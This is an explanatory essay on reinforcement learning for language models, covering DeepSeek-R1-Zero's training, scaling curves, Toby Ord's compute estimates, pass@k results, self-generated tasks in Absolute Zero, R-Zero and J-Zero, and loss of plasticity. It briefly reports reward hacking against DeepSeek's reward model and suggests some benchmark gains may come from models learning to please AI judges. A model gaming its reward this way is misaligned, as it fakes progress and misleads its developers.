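OpenAI reported that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof was still improving as training continued, but it did not publish a training curve. The most detailed public curves come from smaller or older language models. Their scores rise steeply and then approach a ceiling that depends on the model and its training setup.

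### Learning from checked answers

This kind of training needs questions whose answers a program can check, but no person has to show the language model how to solve them. The model writes several solutions to each question, and the program scores them. Training then makes the better solutions more probable and the worse ones less probable, and the updated model writes new solutions.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented example. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its training, and a longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the settings. During training, the model wrote 16 solutions to each question. A solution to a mathematics problem scored 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the score came from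 running the code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for keeping its reasoning and answer in the required format.

The program compares each solution with the others written for the same question:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one solution is right, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26, so a rare success has a much larger effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from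 the question.

### R1-Zero's learning curve

Guo and colleagues tracked the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students. With one attempt per problem, the score rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. A majority vote among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average for human contestants. The run took 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 solutions per question, so the model learned from about 5.3 million solutions. By comparison, AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess.

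The model's solutions also grew steadily longer, although nobody had told it to write more. It increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Part of the gain therefore comes from test-time compute, because the trained model does much more work before it answers. The curve does not show how much of the gain comes from this extra work and how much comes from better reasoning.

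Allowing longer solutions also helped. DeepSeek limited solutions to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and then doubled the limit. The score and the length of the solutions both jumped at that point, much as KataGo's rating jumped when its developers cut the learning rate.

### Human text and a finite list of questions

AlphaZero started from random weights, whereas R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. That text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this training enabled the base model to write plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then sort and strengthen. A network with random weights would almost never write a correct solution to a contest problem, so it would have little to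 learn from.

The questions were also finite, and most came from people. DeepSeek's published list for reinforcement learning contains about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them generated by software. The size of R1-Zero's own list is less clear, because DeepSeek reports that the run made 1.6 passes over its data. That would imply about 208,000 questions, far more than the 80,000 listed.

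Unlike an opponent in self-play, a fixed list of questions does not get harder as the model improves. Longer training can still help, because progress on some questions can help the model learn to answer harder ones, but eventually the list has no questions left at a useful level of difficulty.

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs off the list because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. A system that writes its proofs in Lean avoids that problem, but R1-Zero worked in ordinary language. A correct final answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

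### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how such curves continue as compute increases. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. In most of them, they trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the list repeatedly, and tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. They fitted the results with this formula:

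R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of correct solutions after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and the exponent B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.6. At the midpoint compute, the fraction C_mid/C is 1, so the model has made half of the possible gain of 0.4 and scores 0.40. The other values depend on B:

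| Compute, relative to the midpoint | Score with B = 1 | Score with B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.236 | 0.204 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.596 |
| 100 | 0.596 | 0.600 |

With B = 1, the first tenfold increase in compute past the midpoint adds 0.16 and the next adds about 0.03. With B = 2, the model gets as far with ten times the midpoint compute as it would with a hundred times if B were 1, but in neither case does it pass 0.6, however much compute is added.

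The formula applies to one model with one set of training problems, so it corresponds to the curve of a single network in Jones's Hex experiments, which was also S-shaped, and not to the frontier Jones drew through the best networks of all sizes. The fitted ceiling for the best method was only 0.61, so the maximum possible score of 1 does not explain the plateau.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first half of their longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. For a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the score up to 45,000. The forecasts were good over a doubling or tripling of compute, but they are weaker evidence on whether A is a true ceiling, because no run went ten or a hundred times beyond the data used to fit it.

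### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues tried many changes to the training method and the model:

| Change | Ceiling | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | much higher | passed the smaller model's score with a sixth of its compute |
| Longer solutions allowed (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | higher | slower at first |
| More solutions in each training step | higher | slower at first |
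| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | 0.61 instead of 0.52 | not consistently better |
| A different formula for turning scores into weight changes | much higher | faster |
| Writing new solutions without waiting for each weight update to finish | about the same | much faster |
| Dropping questions the model gets right at least 90% of the time | higher | small gain |

The rows on arithmetic, the scoring formula and dropped questions come from tests that added one change at a time to a basic method. Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into a method they call ScaleRL and removed them one at a time. This time the changes mostly affected speed and hardly moved the ceiling. When they ran ScaleRL three times, the ceilings varied by about 0.02 either way, so differences smaller than that may be due to chance.

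The two sets of tests are compatible if several of the changes protect against the same kinds of instability, so that removing any one of them from ScaleRL does little harm. The precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model under ScaleRL, but it still helped the larger one. Khatri and colleagues also warn that a method that looks better in a short run can turn out worse in a long one. Larger training steps, for example, looked worse early on but did better later.

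A high score on held-back problems from the same collection does not guarantee progress on other tests. In runs with few solutions per training step, scores on outside tests stopped rising while the score on the held-back problems kept improving. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. How well each predicted later results depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

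### What a given gain costs

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, estimated how much compute further progress would take, using charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning models. One chart showed that 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score of o1, the first of these models, from about 33% to 66%. Another showed that 100 times as much thinking per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%.

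On a logarithmic scale, the line for training rises half as steeply as the line for thinking, so the same gain requires twice as many tenfold increases. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much thinking or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3, o1's successor, fits this estimate. Its score rises from about 26% to 88% as training increases 10,000-fold.

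Such increases added little to the total training compute at first because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of it. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the compute for the original training on text. In Ord's example, raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of the compute used for the original training adds about 9% to the total. To get the same gain from longer thinking, the company would have to generate three times as many tokens in every answer.

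Once reinforcement learning costs as much as the original training, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached this point, and Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close behind.

Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match a full step between GPT generations, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each step had used about 100 times as much training on text, which Ord estimates is equivalent to about 1,000 times as much thinking, and therefore about a million times as much reinforcement learning. He cites Jones for the exchange rate between training and thinking, but Jones's Hex results imply a lower one. On the 9×9 board, ten times the training was equivalent to about 15 times the search, so 100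 times the training was equivalent to about 225 times the search. With that figure, Ord's method gives about 50,000 times as much reinforcement learning instead of a million. A company that already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on text still couldn't afford that increase.

One reason for the poor return is that the model learns little from each attempt. When it trains on text, it can compare its prediction with the actual next token at every position. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as training on text.

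### Replies to Ord's estimate

Readers disputed several parts of the argument in the comments below the essay. One, posting as Peter, pointed out that xAI's chart had no numbers and so supported little beyond the claim that Grok 4 used more reinforcement learning than Grok 3. Peter also thought that better methods and artificially generated data could make training more efficient. Yarrow Bouchard replied that a million-fold increase would be out of reach in any case if reinforcement learning already took about as much compute as training on text.

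Another commenter, Sharmake, agreed that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model has already learned from text, but denied that training on more text had stopped improving models. If more text still helps, a slowdown in reinforcement learning would matter less. A fourth commenter, MattJ, argued that companies with so much money at stake would look for a more efficient method, and cited Khatri and colleagues as evidence that results depend heavily on the method. Bouchard answered that nobody can forecast progress by assuming a discovery that hasn't happened yet.

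A separate reply, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, estimates that better algorithms make compute about 3 times as effective each year and that better hardware adds a factor of 1.4, which together give a tenfold gain in effective compute about every 1.6 years. At that rate, a 10,000-fold gain would take a little over six years and a million-fold gain nearly ten, even with no increase in spending. This assumes that reinforcement learning benefits from better algorithms as much as other training does.

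Ord's evidence was also limited. It came mainly from one company's charts and mostly concerned one mathematics contest, and OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the o1 charts. He expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning for little compute after GPT-5, but within about a year AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The slowdown he forecast has not appeared in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes result used 10,000 agents, which partly fits his view that future gains would come from more computation at test time. Claude's 3-SAT algorithm fits that view less well, because Claude needed far fewer tokens for its core. Neither company has disclosed how much reinforcement learning went into its model, so these results can't test his exchange rate directly.

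### New abilities or more reliable ones

A model can improve its score by learning to solve problems it could not solve before, or by more reliably solving problems it could already solve occasionally. If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, its gains will end once the model reliably solves every problem it could sometimes solve at the start.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. A model that rarely solves a problem gets little credit for it with one attempt and nearly full credit with several hundred.

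An invented test with two problems illustrates the difference. Before training, the model solves the first problem on 30% of attempts and the second on 2%. Training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero:

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, the score with a single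 attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the score with 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems in one school mathematics test and found that the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems it got right. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is close to impossible because an answer has to pass a whole set of tests. They also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms and found little difference between them.

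By contrast, distillation, which trains a smaller model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the score at every number of attempts. This shows that pass@k can detect added abilities. But distillation depends on a stronger model, so a system can't use it to keep improving on its own.

The evidence on the other side comes from ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues. According to Khatri and colleagues, the project involved training a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks, with measures to keep the training stable and the answers varied. Liu and colleagues reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. Yue and colleagues had left open whether longer training might have this effect. Khatri and colleagues' longest run used about six times as much compute as ProRL, but they measured the average success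 of single attempts, so their results don't settle whether longer training gives a model new abilities.

### How both sides can be right

Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised success with many attempts on some tasks and lowered it on others. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. On most mathematics tests, the success rate rose with one attempt but fell with 1,024, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a reasoning task, the Qwen model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. The gains with many attempts tended to appear where the base model had done badly.

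The researchers also compared the Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, using 16 solutions per question from each version. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. In one programming problem about finding patterns in text, all the base model's solutions compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves a sorted list.

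The base model may still have been able to use those strategies, because a strategy that it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 solutions. Cheng and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which training adds no strategies and only changes how often the language model uses each one.

Suppose a language model uses one of three strategies each time it attempts a certain kind of problem: trial and error 90% of the time, working backwards 9% and recursion (splitting a problem into smaller copies of itself) 1%. Training rewards only working backwards and recursion. In an idealised case, it eliminates trial and error and keeps the other two in their original proportions, so recursion rises from 1% to 10%. On a new problem that only recursion can solve, the chance of success in 16 attempts rises from 15% to 81%. On a problem that only trial and error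 can solve, the same training reduces the chance from almost 100% to zero.

Whether the improvement on the first problem counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training raises this to once in 100. With 1,024 attempts, the chance of success rises from about 10% to nearly 100%, which looks like a new ability. With 100,000 attempts, the base model would almost certainly have solved it too. Yue and colleagues accept that even random text would contain a solution if there were enough of it, so they limit their claim to realistic numbers of attempts. AlphaZero's first, untrained network could also have played a perfect game by chance, but nobody would conclude that it already knew how to play chess.

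Yue and colleagues therefore give good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed list of problems can narrow what a model is able to solve. They don't show that this always happens, or that repeated gains on rare successes cannot build up to something new. Cheng and colleagues trained for only 200 steps, so their experiments provide little evidence about very long runs. The strongest results in both papers also come from models with at most 32 billion weights, far smaller than DeepSeek's.

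### Tasks that a program cannot check

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code would matter more if the gains carried over to other work. R1, the version of R1-Zero that DeepSeek prepared for ordinary users, gives some evidence on whether they do. DeepSeek trained it in stages, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores before and after each one. The first stage of reinforcement learning concentrated on reasoning, and the second also used reward models, networks trained to predict which answers people would find helpful or safe.

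| Test | Reasoning stage | Mixed stage |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 → 63.5 | 64.6 → 65.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 74.1 → 83.8 | 83.1 → 84.0 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 71.7 → 72.0 | 78.1 → 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (preferred answers) | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

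Between the two stages, DeepSeek also trained the model on about 800,000 example answers, which accounts for the other changes in the scores. The reasoning stage greatly improved scores in mathematics and on a broad test of knowledge, but it barely changed instruction-following, and of the two tests of preferred answers, one score rose and the other fell. Scores on those two tests rose sharply only when DeepSeek rewarded preferred answers directly. Part of that rise may come from the model learning to give the kind of answer the judge scores highly, because DeepSeek built its helpfulness training data with the same style of judging instructions that Arena-Hard uses.

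Cheng and colleagues also found that gains in one subject carry over unevenly to others. Training on the same mathematics problems moved the Qwen and Gemma models' scores in opposite directions on many tests in other subjects. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the Qwen model's training improved its programming but not its performance in every other area. A developer can't assume that a model trained for longer on mathematics will become better at planning, or even that it will keep its existing skills.

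DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the mixed stage, because longer training against the reward model led to reward hacking. For tasks with no reliable score, DeepSeek relied on examples prepared by people and kept reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

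## Finding new tasks and keeping what is learned

AlphaZero always faces new problems at about the right difficulty because it plays against itself, and its weights carry what it learns from one game to the next. R1-Zero trained on a fixed list of questions, which could run out. To keep learning without people, a language model needs tasks that get harder as it improves and a way to store new skills without losing old ones.

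### Models that set their own tasks

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model both write programming exercises and solve them, much as self-play theorem provers write the statements they try to prove. Each exercise has a short program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three missing. If the program doubles a number and adds 1, the model might have to predict the output for the input 3, find an input that gives 11, or write the program from a few examples of inputs and outputs. Python checks the answers by running the program, so no person has to supply them.

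The model earns a reward for setting good exercises as well as for solving them. It attempts each exercise several times, and the reward for setting it is 1 minus the success rate, so an exercise it always solves earns nothing. The exception to this formula is an exercise it never solves, which also earns nothing.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, extended the idea to mathematics questions in ordinary language, which Python cannot check. They started with two copies of one model: a Challenger, which writes questions, and a Solver, which answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger's reward is:

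reward = 1 − 2 · |p − 0.5|

Here p is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. The two systems reward quite different questions:

| Correct (Absolute Zero) or matching (R-Zero) answers out of 10 | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero can favour exercises that the model solves only once in ten attempts, because Python gives the correct answer even when the model rarely finds it. In R-Zero, a question has no credible answer if all ten of the Solver's answers differ, so the Solver trains only on questions where three to seven answers match. R-Zero also lowers the reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Without this penalty, the gain in mathematics was only about half as large.

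Both systems raised models' scores, at least at first. Absolute Zero raised the average scores of programming models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Two models with 7 billion weights gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although they had practised only on programs. R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of a model with 4 billion weights by about 6.5 points in three rounds, and the score of one with 8 billion by about 5.5.

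"Zero data" in the titles of these papers means that people supplied no exercises. Both systems began with models already trained on human text, and in Absolute Zero the stronger models gained more. A 7-billion-weight model trained on extra code started 3.6 points behind a related model without that extra code in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead.

### Why the rounds stop helping

R-Zero's improvement did not last. The smallest model that Huang and colleagues tested, with 0.6 billion weights, did best after one round and then got worse. The 4-billion-weight model improved for three rounds and dropped sharply in the fourth. The Solver trained for only 15 steps in each round, so both models began to decline within 60 steps.

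The Challenger's questions got harder over the rounds. The Solver from the first round got 59% of that round's questions right, but only 47% of those from the third. But as the questions got harder, the majority vote picked the right answer less often. When Huang and colleagues compared the Solver's majority answers with GPT-4o's, the share that agreed fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. In a separate check of 500 questions, with Gemini as the marker, the share fell from 71% to 49% over the same rounds.

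Wrong answers are probably only part of the explanation. The smallest model peaked when 71% of its training answers were right, while the 4-billion-weight model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that model collapse also played a part.

They also tried having a single model write and answer the questions. Its performance peaked after one round, and from the start 63% of its majority answers were correct, compared with 71% for two models. Absolute Zero also uses a single model for both parts, but Python supplies the answers, so the model isn't rewarded for being confident in a wrong answer.

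Training on questions written by people still worked slightly better than R-Zero. The 4-billion-weight model averaged about 50.6 on the mathematics tests after training on a human-labelled set and 49.9 after R-Zero. Training with R-Zero first and then on the human set scored 2.35 points higher than training on the human set alone, so the self-made questions added something the human ones lacked.

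Later projects changed where the tasks or the answers come from. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the Challenger gets a few human examples before it writes questions, and a filter selects human and generated questions of medium difficulty. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the loop to agents that look up answers with a search engine. The proposer gets the highest reward for questions that are hard but checkable, and the reward for simple questions falls as the solver improves. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role for tasks that involve pictures. One model proposes a visual question, another writes code that draws the picture, and a third answers the question.

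### A judge that learns too

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) kept such a loop going for longest, with gains in all ten rounds of the experiment. In the paper's tests, R-Zero and G-Zero both peaked after two rounds. G-Zero trains the Solver on pairs of its own answers, built with hints from the Challenger.

J-Zero scores answers with a third network, the Judge, so it can also practise on tasks such as writing and giving advice. The Challenger gets a higher reward when the Judge gives the Solver's answers a lower average score. If the Judge never changed, it would eventually be unable to tell the Solver's good answers from the bad ones. Chu and colleagues therefore train the Judge in every round, on pairs of answers where they can guess which is better without using the Judge's scores.

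One kind of pair contains the Solver's and the Challenger's answers to the same question, and the Judge learns to prefer the Solver's because only the Solver is trained to answer well. The other kind contains the Solver's direct answer and one the two models assemble by splitting the task into parts, and the Judge learns to prefer the assembled answer.

These guesses are often wrong. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. It rated the Solver's answer above the Challenger's 88% of the time in the first round, but only about 66% of the time later, as the tasks became hard for both. It rated the assembled answer higher only 21% of the time in the first round, because the Solver was still bad at the parts. That share was above half from the fourth round on, and later reached 70% to 80%.

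The average scores for a model with 4 billion weights show how much the changing Judge contributed:

| | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

With a fixed Judge, J-Zero kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off. Training the Judge added 1.7 points on checkable tasks and 4.4 on open-ended ones, so it helped most where there is no other source of scores. But most of the total gain came from having a Judge at all. The Judge was an existing reward model that other developers had trained on preferences selected by people and AI, so J-Zero's practice is free of human data in a narrower sense than its title suggests.

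J-Zero is the best evidence so far that training the judge can postpone the early plateau that Song and colleagues found. But its ten rounds amount to only 150 training steps for the Solver, a small fraction of R1-Zero's run, and Chu and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion weights. Some of the gain on open-ended tasks may also come from learning to write answers that AI judges score highly, since AI models mark those tests too.

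### What counts as open-ended

More rounds of improvement are not the same as improvement without end. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed a definition that makes the difference precise. They consider a system that produces a series of things, such as inventions, scientific papers or versions of a Go program, and an observer who tries to predict the next ones from those so far. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable:

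novel: for any t and T, some later T′ has error(t, T′) > error(t, T)

learnable: for any t < t′ < T, error(t′, T) < error(t, T)

Here error(t, T) is the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. Novelty means that there is always a later product that is harder to predict. Learnability means that studying more of the series always improves the observer's predictions.

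Suppose a Go expert has studied ten versions of a program. She mispredicts 40% of the moves of version 11 and 60% of the moves of version 20, so the later version is more novel. After she has studied 19 versions, her error on version 20 drops to 45%, so the series is also learnable. A television showing random static doesn't stay novel, because once the observer has learned that every picture is random, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Repeatedly switching the television between unrelated channels restores the novelty, but the sequence isn't learnable because past channels don't help to predict the next one.

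Whether AlphaZero counts as open-ended depends on the observer. An observer who already knows perfect play, and predicts only how AlphaZero will score against it, never finds a new version novel. Strong human players do find new versions novel, because the program wins with moves they would not expect, and they improve by studying its games. An average player eventually stops learning from the moves, so for that player AlphaZero is no longer open-ended.

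A finite game eventually runs out of novelty, even for an expert, and Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only for a time. Even a huge number of tasks doesn't guarantee an endless supply of new things to learn. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, had 25 billion task variants to practise on, but its gains in new abilities started to level off after about a month of training because the variants were too similar and the network was too small.

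The definition also doesn't require a system to explore everything. Some Go programs meet it even though they lose to the ring attack. An agent can keep learning without being open-ended if it repeatedly forgets and relearns the same few strategies, which it can avoid only by keeping what it learns.

### Notes or weights

A language model can keep new knowledge as notes or as changes to its weights. Notes are simple, and they are safe because you can delete a wrong one without affecting anything else. Voyager, a 2023 language-model agent that plays Minecraft, checks each new skill before saving it in a library, and combines old skills into new ones without changing the model's weights. But, as in Byrnes's example of the linear algebra textbook, notes don't make the model any better at understanding what it reads.

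Changes to the weights can do that, but they are much harder to manage. Developers normally freeze a language model's weights before release. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) explains that when a network is trained further, the new data usually has too large or too small an effect compared with the old data. Developers usually throw the network away and train a new one on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

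Two different problems make it hard for a network to learn one task after another. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills. It happens because the same weights serve many tasks, so changes that help with a new task can damage an earlier one. For example, a network that knows German may no longer speak it after a course in French. Loss of plasticity is the loss of the ability to learn new skills. A network with this problem still speaks German but can't learn French as well as a fresh network could.

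A known remedy for forgetting is to keep practising the old tasks. KataGo's training did this by mixing games against earlier attackers with games against the latest one. This requires more training as the number of old tasks grows, and it doesn't preserve plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks.

### Networks that stop being able to learn

Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues measured loss of plasticity in three settings. In one, a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, and then moved on to another pair, such as stop signs and school buses. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times and was tested on 200 others. There were 1,000 kinds of picture, enough for about half a million pairs. The pairs were about equally hard on average, so a falling score would mean that the network was getting worse at learning.

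On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, their scores were close to or below those of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. This happened at every learning rate the researchers tried.

In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old kinds, so forgetting could not explain a poor result. At each stage, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same objects. Earlier learning helped at first but hurt after 40 kinds, and by the end the continuing network was 5% less accurate than the fresh one.

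The result most directly relevant to AlphaZero came from a simulated robot ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the standard algorithm coped worse with each change. Even when the friction stayed the same, the ant improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. This is a clear exception to the idea that longer training is better.

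Most of the networks' artificial neurons had become inactive, the weights had grown, and the neurons that still worked had become more alike, so the networks had few useful parts left to adjust.

### Continual backpropagation

The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, keeps ordinary training but resets a few of the least useful units along the way. It measures a unit's usefulness with a running average:

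usefulness = 0.99 · previous usefulness + 0.01 · |output| · (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

Suppose one unit has an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4, so it contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.30. Another has an output of 2 but outgoing weights of only 0.01 and 0.02, so it contributes 2 × (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.06. The second unit is more active but has less influence on the rest of the network, so the algorithm would reset it first.

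A reset gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The reset therefore changes the network's behaviour very little, and further training can gradually give the unit a new use. Because a unit whose outgoing weights are zero looks useless, the algorithm protects it from another reset for a while. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the algorithm reset about one unit in the 512-unit last layer every 200 updates.

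With this change, the network in that experiment no longer fell behind the fresh one. When a small penalty on large weights was added as well, the ant on the constant floor kept improving for the full 50 million steps. The penalty alone helped in many cases. AlphaZero's loss contains a penalty of the same form, which may partly explain why self-play programs have trained for so long without a collapse like the ant's. ELF OpenGo's network, for example, was still gaining strength after a million steps.

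Loss of plasticity could still have contributed to ELF OpenGo's plateau, which Tian and colleagues attributed to the size of the network. A network that had lost plasticity would, like one that was too small, fail to learn the better moves that search found. Training a fresh network of the same size on the latest games would help to separate the two explanations, because size could not have been the limit if the fresh network ended up stronger.

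Dohare and colleagues used small networks because such experiments need thousands of times as much computation as training one network. They could not run the experiments on large language models, so the remedy may not work there. The remedy also addresses only loss of plasticity, not forgetting, since the 100-object experiment kept all the old pictures in training.

### Learning while in use

AlphaProof changed its weights while it worked on a contest problem, but it apparently did not carry the gains over to the next one.

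Two proposals from 2025 aim for agents that never stop learning. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that several of the field's standard assumptions work against this goal. One is the focus on finding an optimal policy, a fixed way of acting that can't be improved. An agent that had found perfect play in chess could stop learning, but an agent in a world too large to master would always have something to relearn. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines Sutton's design for such an agent, in which every component learns continually and the system keeps adjusting a separate learning rate for each weight. Both proposals argue for a research direction without demonstrating a large model that learns this way.

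### The era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, makes a broader case for learning from experience. According to *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog post that largely agrees with them, they argue that a system trained only to reproduce human knowledge can't reliably discover what people don't already know. They propose agents that act in the world, observe the results, and keep improving for as long as they operate.

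Both men have since started companies. Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest first funding round, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Its hires by September included three people who had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, describes a "superlearner" that starts without human text or imitation and learns "in a world built to teach it".

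Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. He calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* gives the goal as a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

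The two companies seem to disagree about where an agent's experience should come from. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Under their "big world hypothesis", the real world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep correcting its approximations against the real world. An agent trained in a simulator would also learn the mistakes of the simulator's designers.

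This objection doesn't apply to chess, where the simulator is the game, and applies little to Absolute Zero, where Python runs each program. It is much stronger for a robot or a business, because nobody can simulate their surroundings exactly. A simulator can still be a useful place to start, and the evidence that continual backpropagation helps an agent walk comes from a simulated ant.

Sutton also says in the interview that the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". This claim goes further than the published experiments, which tested a different problem. Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab have plans, money and staff, but for now the case for them rests on earlier work.

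### Slow experiments and cheap text

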